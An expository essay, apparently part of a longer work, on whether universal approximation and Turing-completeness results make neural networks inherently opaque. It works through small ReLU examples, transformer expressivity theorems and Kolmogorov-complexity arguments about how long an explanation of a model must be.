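# Whether universal computation and flexible learning make learned models inherently hard to explain

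## The argument that universality makes learned models opaque

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network performs well on examples, rather than choosing the weights themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions or trillions of weights.

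A language model's developers can read every one of its weights and record how strongly each internal component responds to any prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) points out that a neuroscientist would envy such data, yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Researchers have worked out how models do a few things, such as simple arithmetic, but nobody can tell from the weights how a large model does most of what it does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of attempts to recover a network's computations, found that the work so far covers toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that the leading laboratories still do not fully understand their own systems.

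Learned models may be hard to explain simply because the research is young, but some writers think there is a deeper reason. Networks can represent almost any function, and general-purpose training picks one by performance alone, so these writers see no reason to expect the result to have a structure that anyone could explain. This is the argument from universality. Testing it requires a few basic concepts, most of which can be introduced with a very small network.

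### A network small enough to read

Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and lights when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be the switch positions, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The right output is 1 (lit) for the settings (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 (unlit) for (0,0) and (1,1).

The commonest type of network, in Hinton's (1992) description, has a layer of input units, a layer of "hidden" units and a layer of output units. The activity of a hidden unit depends on the activities of the inputs and on the weights of the connections between them. For the lamp, two hidden units are enough. Let each one add up its weighted inputs and pass on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

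h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

The first hidden unit responds when only the first switch is up, and the second unit responds when only the second switch is up. The weights here are all 1 or −1, and a person can work out the whole design from them.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, can find those weights automatically. It starts from random weights, measures the network's error on examples, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output is 0.5. With only the first switch up, the network outputs 0.5 where the right answer is 1, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is −1, so a step of size 0.1 takes the weight to 0.6 and the error to 0.16. Repeating such steps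 over all weights and examples can bring the error close to zero. Training a language model repeats the same kind of process trillions of times, with the next word of a text as the right answer.

Here is a second network for the lamp:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

This network counts the raised switches and subtracts two if both are up. (The −1 is a constant that training sets, just as it sets the weights.) Like the first network, it gives the right answer for all four settings. The two networks have the same function (the mapping from inputs to outputs) but different implementations (the computations that produce that mapping).

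In arithmetic, too, different methods can give the same answer. Most people learn one way to multiply at school, but pocket calculators, according to *Connectionism Reconsidered*, use another, called multiplication à la Russe. To multiply 13 by 12, this method repeatedly halves 13, dropping remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), and doubles 12 as many times (12, 24, 48, 96). It then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones, which gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. A user who sees only the answer can't easily tell which method the machine used.

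Sometimes the difference affects the outputs. If we replace the lamp's switches with sliders and set both to 0.5, the first network gives 0 and the second gives 1. Both had zero error on the four original settings, so their error there could not have favoured either one. More generally, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two trained networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed systems, and that researchers need to study their internal structure.

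### What people want from an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want any of three things: to predict its behaviour, to know the mechanism by which it gets from input to output, or to grasp it through an account they can hold in mind and reason with. All three are easy for the lamp. A table with four lines predicts everything it does, the formulas give the mechanism, and a child can hold in mind the rule that it is lit when exactly one switch is up.

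In larger systems, people can know the mechanism without understanding the behaviour, or the reverse. Anyone who can multiply can predict a calculator's answers without knowing its method. For the opposite case, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would ever recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

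Research on neural networks mostly tries to find the mechanism. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as seeking to reverse engineer a model's computations completely. But researchers often want the mechanism so that they can predict what a model will do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries about harmful actions that a model's makers did not intend. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that people cannot meaningfully predict such behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand the model's internal mechanisms.

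"Opaque" needs an equally careful definition, and philosophers of computing still start from Humphreys's definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complicated for any person or team to repeat or follow in practice.

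Both definitions are relative to an agent, so a process opaque to a person need not be opaque to a different kind of agent. In the first sense, a process opaque today may also be transparent next year. For example, Humphreys wrote that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The definitions also depend on what counts as epistemically relevant, which varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, a step that one reader needs as part of the justification may be trivial to another.

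Under a strict reading of the first definition, not knowing even one element of a process is enough to make it opaque. Humphreys noted that a reader could easily define partial and full versions of opacity. San Pedro goes further in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* and argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. This matters for trained networks because the practical dispute is usually over how much people can find out, and about which parts.

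### The four steps

"Universal" has two meanings in this debate. A universal machine, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is a single machine that can compute anything any computer can, given a suitable program and enough memory and time. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its finite memory. A class of networks is universal in another sense, called universal approximation, if some member of the class comes as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded domain. Learning methods can be general too, in that they fit many kinds of function from data without anyone telling them the form of the solution. The argument from universality draws on all of these. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

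1. Networks and the methods that train them are universal.
2. What they can realise includes functions, and implementations of functions, that have no transparent structure.
3. Training selects for performance and not for legibility, so it usually ends in one of these.
4. No general method could explain them.

The first step of the argument rests on theorems. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) says that networks can approximate arbitrary continuous functions and that people can interpret them only to a limited extent. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives a proof that a large enough network can implement any circuit exactly.

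In the second step, a computation has transparent structure if it can be divided into parts whose roles someone can state and whose combination accounts for the output. Both lamp networks have this structure. If a lamp instead had twenty switches, and a coin toss decided its response to each of the 1,048,576 possible settings, the function would have essentially no such parts. An implementation can also lack transparent structure when the function is simple. If a lamp network gained a thousand hidden units, with tangled weights whose contributions cancel on all four settings, the lamp would behave as before, but the weights would no longer show why. Step 2 could be true in either of these ways, and establishing one does not establish the other.

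Step 3 moves from what is possible to what usually happens. People with very different expectations about interpretability accept at least its first half. OpenAI says it designs the rules for training its models but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Amodei writes that AI models, both in how they learn and in how they run, are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Whether the results are illegible in most cases is a further, empirical question.

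The argument's last step is that no single procedure could explain every learned network. This is compatible with a lucky or patient researcher explaining individual networks.

### Who has argued this way

A version of the second and third steps is more than thirty years old. David A. Robinson, who studied how the brain moves the eyes, compared real neurons with the hidden units of trained networks in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), an article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Engineers use networks to control systems too complex for conventional solutions, and Robinson wrote that examining single hidden units would defeat the purpose because they would be "largely uninterpretable". He thought it futile to explain any real neural network cell by cell.

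His evidence came from a system that physiologists knew unusually well. In a companion paper, Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, describes three commands that converge near the neurons driving the eye muscles. One keeps the gaze steady while the head turns, another makes the eyes jump to a target, and the third lets them track a moving object. A block diagram of this shows three arrows meeting. A microelectrode in the same region finds neurons that fire at a rate

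R = R₀ + r_p·E_p + r_v·E_v + r_s·E_s

where R₀ is a background rate, the three E terms are the eye velocities that tracking, head movement and jumps call for, and the coefficients r vary from neuron to neuron in a seemingly random way. Anastasio and Robinson trained a small network on the same problem, starting from random weights, and its hidden units came to follow the same equation.

Robinson understood this network in the sense that he could say what it does as a whole, which is to spread the three signals over the hidden units and reassemble them in the right amounts at the output. But he learned little from single units. He feared that in more complicated systems the units would give little information about what the system does, "never mind how", and he suggested that brain scientists might have to settle for understanding at higher levels of organisation. His argument does not use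 universality, and it concerns implementations, since the function itself was simple and known.

Some recent writers do make this argument. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes people's poor understanding of how networks work inside as a drawback that comes with the networks' "huge expressiveness and universality". This is a passing remark in a technical paper, but the policy analyst Dean Ball makes a sustained case in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a response to a United States Senate roadmap that encouraged committees to consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball warns that networks may "never be perfectly explainable" because they are emergent orders, organised systems with no organiser, like markets or biological evolution. He thinks such systems are almost always inscrutable because they arise from a search through vast spaces of possibilities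 for whatever works. He draws support from an essay by Stephen Wolfram on computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes there is no substantially quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them. Ball infers that, if Wolfram is right, there would seem to be a trade-off between how interpretable a network is and how powerful it is.

Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, "maybe even very predictable", and he praises mechanistic interpretability, which had done better than he expected. His doubt is about rational explanation, so he thinks the first of the three aims is largely achievable but despairs of fully achieving the other two.

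Other writers on AI policy support the fourth step with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that limits what any program can decide about all other programs. They infer that nobody can ever give a complete account of a network capable of universal computation.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) defends a still more radical thesis, that no complete set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model can do. Cheng reasons that such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program of explicit if-then rules of the kind AI researchers built before neural networks became dominant, and that expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models. But the historical record covers only rule sets that people managed to write, while the proof needs the claim to hold for every rule set that people could read, however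 long it is and whoever or whatever wrote it.

### The strong and the weak conclusion

The argument leaves unclear how much universality itself contributes to opacity. The strong conclusion is that any system with enough expressive power would be opaque however it was trained, so making a model transparent would require reducing that power. The weak conclusion is that universality permits opacity but other factors cause it, such as the training objective, the data or the size of the model. An impossibility argument can rest on size alone. Marcus Arvan, writing in Scientific American in 2025, called the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend "a fool's errand" and named scale as the basic issue.

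Ball leans towards the strong conclusion, with hedges. Amodei's diagnosis fits the weak one. He agrees that nobody designs the mechanisms inside a model and that nothing in training makes them legible, but he said in April 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. The two largely agree about how networks are formed but disagree about whether that permanently limits how well they can be explained.

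The two conclusions differ in what they require of the third step. What training selects depends on gradient descent, the data and the objective, as well as on what networks can represent. The strong conclusion therefore requires deriving step 3 from universality or showing that the other steps are enough without it. The weak conclusion requires neither, but it leaves open the possibility that a different objective or better tools would yield a model that people can explain.

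## What the universality theorems prove about neural networks

Step 1 of the argument rests on theorems of two kinds, about approximation and about computation.

### Any curve from enough bumps

In 1989 George Cybenko proved universal approximation for networks with a single hidden layer of units with an S-shaped response (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) extended the result to a wider range of functions, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available".

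Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, give a modern version. Take any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Let ρ be the activation function, which is what a hidden unit does to its weighted sum. If ρ is continuous and not a polynomial, then there is a finite sum

N(x) = a₁ρ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖρ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

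that stays within ε of f(x) for every x in the box. Here k is the number of hidden units, and the a, w and b are the network's weights.

With one input, a reader can check this by hand. The lamp networks used the activation max(0, x), which engineers call a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Three of them make a bump:

bump(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2)

Below 0, all three terms are zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so the bump climbs from 0 to 1. At 1, the second term changes the slope from +1 to −1, and the bump falls back to 0. At 2, the third term cancels the slope, and the bump stays at 0. The result is shaped like a tent, and different weights make it narrower or taller, or shift it to the right.

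A sum of tent-shaped functions can approximate a continuous curve. The tents stand at evenly spaced points along the horizontal axis, each as tall as the curve at that point and falling to zero at the neighbouring points. Between two neighbouring points, one tent falls while the next rises, so their sum is a straight line joining two points on the curve. A continuous curve hardly changes over a small enough step, so close enough spacing brings the lines as near to the curve as desired. For the curve x² between 0 and 1, ten steps leave an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred steps at most 0.000025.

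With more inputs, the tents become hills on a grid. ReLU networks with enough layers can build these too, because they can represent any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. But the number of hills grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten grid points per input, two inputs would take a hundred hills. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the number of hills would be a 1 followed by 784 zeros.

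*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the universal approximation theorem doesn't specify how many neurons a given accuracy requires or how to find the weights, so an excellent approximation may exist that gradient descent never finds. Higher accuracy doesn't always require more neurons. According to *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024), some activation functions allow a very small, fixed number of hidden neurons to approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. The detail of the target function must then be encoded in the network's parameters, since the number of neurons doesn't grow with it.

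The theorem also leaves open how the network computes its output, since it constrains only the output itself. The tents that approximate x² amount to a table of values with straight lines drawn between the entries, and they are just as easy to read. Such tables are universal approximators, and so are polynomials, by a theorem of Weierstrass that is much older than neural networks. Nobody thinks tables and polynomials are opaque for that reason. A polynomial with a billion coefficients fitted to text would probably be as hard to read as a language model, but the cause would be its size and the fitting.

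### Networks as universal machines

The other kind of universality concerns computation. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every such machine. The lamp networks can't do this because they run once and stop, but it is possible for a recurrent network, which takes its own activity as input and runs again.

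Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in the early 1990s by storing the tape in the digits of a number. They write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, then read the result as a fraction in base 4. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. To read the first symbol, the network checks whether the number is at least 3/4 or at most 1/2. To remove that symbol, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit, which gives 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, the code for 0, 1. To write a symbol, it adds the digit and divides by 4. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between 1/2 and 3/4, where the network's output can change gradually from one symbol to the other. Ordinary binary would not work because numbers just below and just above 1/2 have different first digits, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump.

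Storing the tape in a number requires more precision as the tape gets longer. Each extra cell takes two more bits, so a 64-bit number can hold at most 32 cells. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that, in general, the number of bits must grow in proportion to the tape the machine uses.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's 2025 result combines the two kinds of universality. They construct one fixed ReLU network, at most twelve units wide, that takes an input x, a tolerance and a number encoding the description of a function f. By running repeatedly on its own output, the network computes f(x) to within the tolerance for every x in the box. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with the time a Turing machine would need. The hard part was converting an arbitrary x into the special digit code, since any continuous conversion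 must produce errors near some points. To solve this, they run two slightly shifted converters side by side, with a signal that flags errors.

This network uses the same weights for every function it computes. Someone could know the role of each unit and still not know what the network would compute next, because that depends on the description in its input. Similarly, an engineer may completely understand a laptop's processor but not the program it is running. The same work includes a ReLU network only three units wide that can simulate a Turing machine, so a universal network need not be very large.

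### One pass through a transformer

Language models are transformers, a kind of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result. A single run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass.

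Early proofs that transformers are Turing complete assumed unlimited precision. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made the more realistic assumption that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has about log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in the input. They proved that, under this assumption, a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can reproduce the entire forward pass. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates.

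Kolaitis and Sengupta explain the basic idea of such proofs in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A small circuit of fixed depth can compute each part of a layer, using threshold gates to average the n numbers in attention. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so stacking these circuits gives a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the text. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in n.

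A fixed depth is a problem when the steps of a task have to happen one after another. Suppose each symbol in a long text changes the state of a simple machine, and each change depends on the state before it. If standard conjectures are right, a single forward pass cannot track every such machine exactly at every length, solve every system of linear equations, or always decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. Nobody has proved these conjectures, and it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits also apply only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a particular model might handle every case its users ever try.

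Transformers gain power when they write out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. Each new token joins the input to the next forward pass, so the text works as a memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps, using an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered architecture for the positive results. The table combines these findings with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

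| Intermediate steps for n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Enough to track any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs use the written tokens as a log of a Turing machine's run. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol the head is now reading, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last step at which the head was over the same cell, and looks up what the machine wrote there. The text a real language model writes before its answer is not necessarily a faithful record of how it reached that answer.

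In many of these proofs, the numbers inside the transformer need more bits as the input grows. But Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the stretch of text it can read back, is long enough. The window acts as a queue. The transformer reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the end, so the whole tape circulates through the window.

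Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer of finite precision is Turing complete, even with chain of thought, and that none can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. This appears to conflict with Li and Wang's result because the two groups assume different transformers. Li and Wang let attention go entirely to the best-matching positions and adjust the position codes to suit the length of the window. Qiao and colleagues keep the usual versions of both, so in very long texts rounding makes the position codes repeat and turns small attention weights into zero. They also proved that a system that runs such a transformer in a loop, with an external memory and simple tools, is Turing complete.

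So computational universality is a property of a network combined with a loop and a memory that can grow without limit. A single forward pass has neither, and it always finishes, which matters for arguments from undecidability. Yet researchers find a forward pass very hard to explain when they try to trace how a model chose its next token, and Turing completeness can't be the reason. If anything, the limits of a forward pass might make it a little easier to explain, since Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that threshold circuits are a good formalism for describing the mechanisms researchers extract from transformers.

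### Ten units or 512

The theorems don't specify how a network computes a function, even one that it can easily compute in one pass. An example is the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A staircase lamp with two switches computes their parity. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and in 512 of them an odd number of switches are on.

One network counts. Let s be the sum of the ten bits, and let

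output = relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1) + 2 relu(s − 2) − … − 2 relu(s − 9)

As s goes from 0 to 10, the output zigzags between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when s is odd. This takes ten hidden units.

Another network has a separate unit for each of the 512 odd settings. The unit for the setting in which only the first three bits are 1 is

relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − … − x₁₀ − 2)

Each unit gives 1 for one odd setting and 0 for all the others, and the output is the sum of all 512 units. The two lamp networks were small versions of these designs. The first recognised each odd setting, and the second counted. With twenty bits, the counting network needs 20 units and the recognising network needs 524,288.

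The two networks give the same outputs on all 1,024 settings, but deleting a unit affects them differently. Without the unit relu(s − 5), the counting network is wrong on all 386 settings with more than five 1s, whereas deleting a unit from the recognising network makes it wrong on only one setting.

Both networks have transparent structure, but the counting network is more helpful because its formula shows the rule it follows. A person who reads through the other network finds 512 patterns and still has to notice that each one contains an odd number of 1s. Universality does not settle which kind of network training would find.

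### Programs written into weights

If a class of networks can carry out any computation, it can carry out the ones that people already understand. The proofs often build such networks explicitly. Bournez and colleagues, for example, show how to turn a program with loops and conditions into a ReLU network in which every part has a role that its builder can state. They number the program's commands, and one part of the network works out which command comes next. Other parts compute the results of all the commands at once, and each subtracts 1 from its result unless its command is the current one. The results lie between 0 and 1, so the unwanted ones become zero or negative, and the ReLUs set them all to zero. The conditions have to leave gaps, for the same reason that the tape code needed one.

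People have done the same for transformers. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates RASP programs, such as ones that sort a sequence or count how often each token occurs, into transformer weights. Researchers can test their explanation methods on the resulting networks because the mechanisms are already known. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects further techniques for building algorithms into weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that correctly evaluates a threshold circuit described in its prompt.

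Universality therefore guarantees that a readable network exists for any task someone can program, provided the network has enough resources. Because the theorems allow both readable and tangled networks, universality is a weak premise for arguing that networks are inherently opaque. The guarantee is less useful in practice, because people mostly train networks for tasks nobody knows how to program, such as continuing an arbitrary text.

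An argument from the philosophy of science gives universality a more modest role in opacity. It holds that a model's transparency depends mainly on the purpose for which people built it, and less on its computational properties. Around 1950 the economist A. W. Phillips built a hydraulic model of a national economy, in which flows of water represented flows of money. Its valves stood for something in the economy because Phillips had designed them to. A computer simulating the same economy has no such valves. Its circuits can run any program, and even a single algorithm can serve unrelated subjects. Physicists used random sampling to model the ignition of nuclear bombs, for example, and statisticians use it for inference. The structure of a universal machine therefore doesn't determine what its parts stand for, and people have to settle that in some other way.

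This seems right about computers in general, and it explains how a fully documented machine can still be uninformative about its subject. But purpose cannot be the only factor, because the two parity networks serve the same purpose and one is much easier to learn from. Unlike a computer that has not yet been programmed, a trained network also has fixed weights, which may give its parts definite roles that nobody intended. In Anastasio and Robinson's network, for example, the hidden units came to follow the same equation as neurons in the brain.

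## How long an explanation must be, and whether people could follow it

According to step 2 of the argument, some of what a network can realise has no transparent structure. For functions, a simple count shows how common this is, at least if "no structure" means "no short description".

### Counting functions and programs

A rule for the ten-switch lamp specifies on or off for each of its 1,024 settings, so there are 2^1024 different rules. A program is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^1000 strings shorter than 1,000 bits. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one rule in 2^24 (about 16.8 million) has a program that short. Most of these programs are only slightly shorter than a plain list of the lamp's on/off values, which takes 1,024 bits.

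Adding switches doesn't make a rule more likely to have a program shorter than the list. With twenty switches, the list takes 1,048,576 bits, and still fewer than one rule in 16 million has a program more than 24 bits shorter.

The length of the shortest program that computes a function f is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f). More exactly,

K(f) = the smallest length of any program p such that U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x

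where U is a universal machine. Using a different machine, or a different programming language, changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a program can always include a translator from one language to another. Parity has a low complexity however many switches there are, since the counting method needs only a short program. A lamp that follows coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to the length of its list.

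Step 2 is therefore true of almost all functions. This would be bad news for anyone explaining networks if training drew a function at random from all the possible ones, but it can't do that. Suppose a language model reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible full-length prompts has 4,699 digits, and a list of answers would need at least one entry for each. A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 trillion bits, a number with 14 digits. Compared with the list, the weights are already an absurdly short description, so every model that fits on a computer is one of the rare exceptions. (Training may also favour simple functions among those that fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias.)

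But 16 trillion bits is far too much to read. At one weight per second, a reader would need about 32,000 years. The number of bits is irrelevant to whether someone could find a description shorter or clearer than the weights, which is what matters in practice.

### Explanation as a shorter program

Shrisha Rao builds a theory of explanation on Kolmogorov complexity in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. An explanation of a model f is another function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. To make "interpret" precise, Rao sets a threshold of k bits, which stands for human cognitive capacity, and counts g as interpretable if K(g) is at most k. The error of an explanation is either its largest disagreement with the model on any input (the worst-case error) or its average disagreement over the inputs that occur (the expected error). Two quantities then describe how explainable a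 model is:

ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation with at most k bits
κ(δ) = the smallest number of bits that allows an error of at most δ

The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If an explanation g is significantly simpler than the model f, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. That would make f no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

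An explanation shorter than the shortest program that reproduces a model's outputs must get some of those outputs wrong. This follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest program", and it applies equally to software that people write by hand. Suppose a payroll program contains 10,000 tax rules, and no shorter program pays everyone the same amounts. Any shorter summary then gets somebody's pay wrong. Accountants can still work out an employee's pay, because they look up the rules that apply to that employee.

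The theorem also applies only to functions, because Rao deliberately leaves implementation out of the definition of an AI system. The parity network with 512 hidden units has the same Kolmogorov complexity as the one with ten, because they compute the same function. There is a short, perfectly accurate explanation of what the larger network computes, however many weights it has. So the theorem doesn't support the other version of step 2, in which a simple function has a tangled implementation.

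Showing that an explanation is wrong on at least one input is a weak result, so Rao tries to show more, claiming in one lemma that any explanation simpler than the model must also have some expected error. This is correct for a finite set of inputs if each has some chance of occurring, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a lamp with twenty switches is off whenever the last switch is down, and coin tosses decided whether it is on or off for each of the other 524,288 settings. The function almost certainly has a complexity of about half a million bits. But if the last switch is stuck down, the explanation "always off" is right every time anyone uses the lamp.

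The proof goes wrong where it deals with inputs that never occur. It replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on every input that does occur. The proof then claims that the simpler model, plus a list of corrections for the remaining inputs, would describe the original in less space than its shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. In the lamp's case, the corrections are half a million coin tosses, so the combined description is no shorter and there is no contradiction.

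The failure matters for language models because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish that nobody will type. An explanation could be simple and accurate for the text people write but miss what the model does with the rest. Whether that is good enough depends on the explanation's purpose. Attackers can search for strange inputs that make a model misbehave, so anyone who wants a guarantee against attacks has to consider the worst case.

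Rao has another theorem about random functions, such as the coin-toss lamp. Its proof shows that an explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full list, or 189,000 bits for this lamp, will almost certainly get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. That is enough to confirm that nobody could sum up the lamp in a paragraph. But Rao states the theorem for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong. With twenty switches, someone could store 90 percent of the answers and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common among them. That description would be about 100,000 bits shorter than the list and wrong on at most 5 percent of settings.

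For smooth functions, the limits on explanation length depend on the number of inputs, d. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. A table of its values on a grid can then explain it to within an error of δ, using roughly (L/δ)^d entries. This is an upper limit, and some smooth functions have much shorter explanations. For example, one line of code computes the average of a thousand inputs exactly. Rao also claims a lower limit for every smooth function, but the average is a counterexample. The proof treats L as the rate at which the function actually changes, when L is only the fastest rate allowed.

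A more hopeful theorem accounts for which inputs occur. If data with 1,000 variables lies close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. Many researchers believe real images and text lie close to such low-dimensional surfaces.

### Explaining one decision at a time

Someone refused a loan needs an explanation of that decision, not of every decision the bank's model could make. Rao proves that explaining a model near a single input is, on average, no harder than explaining all of it. A smooth model's output hardly changes close enough to the chosen input, so a single number can approximate it there. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a constant is accurate enough for every input within 0.05 of the chosen one.

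The paper then claims that the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically with the size of the neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into many small regions and assumes that a short program could return the right value for each without storing the values. It doesn't explain where the program would get them. The proof therefore establishes the claim only for neighbourhoods so small that the model is nearly constant, where the explanation gives almost no information. For example, an applicant learns little from being told that nearly identical applications get nearly identical scores.

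Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao argues that models can become too complex for people to understand, and that the error of any explanation people could follow becomes substantial as the gap between the model's complexity and human capacity widens. But the bound on that error doesn't grow with the gap. It is the smallest change that one wrong output could make, so it can be the same for a model slightly beyond human capacity as for one vastly beyond it, and it is practically zero when outputs vary continuously. The argument therefore shows only that a simple explanation of a complex enough model must be wrong somewhere. One wrong answer in a trillion would satisfy the theorem, and a regulator could reasonably call that negligible.

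Rao sees a possible contradiction in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a doctor can interpret a diagnosis without a smaller copy of the system that made it. The paper's practical advice, which is better than the theorem, is that rules should state, for each purpose, which inputs matter and how much error is tolerable.

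### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask how far people could compress the abilities they most want from networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and teach it to students, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call a meaningful understanding.

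Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to write one in instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think good play in Go has a heavy tail of rules, so unless a player learns an enormous number of them, the rest still matter a great deal.

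Lillicrap and Kording argue that explanations of object recognition and language must be long because the world is complicated. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and one estimate is that they store about 1.5 megabytes of information in learning their language. A network that performs as well as people do must contain a comparable amount of information, and most of it has to come from the data. Lillicrap and Kording expect models to be simple where the world is simple, as with the gaze-steadying reflex that Robinson studied.

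They also have some evidence from networks themselves. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't read the compressed versions. This shows the limits of the methods people had tried, but it doesn't show that no compact description exists.

Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough to make good predictions without mentioning single atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison works, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They suggest explaining how a system learns, in terms of its objective, architecture and learning rule, instead of how it works.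 They do not claim to have proved that a trained network is impossible to understand, and they allow that someone may one day find a language for describing it.

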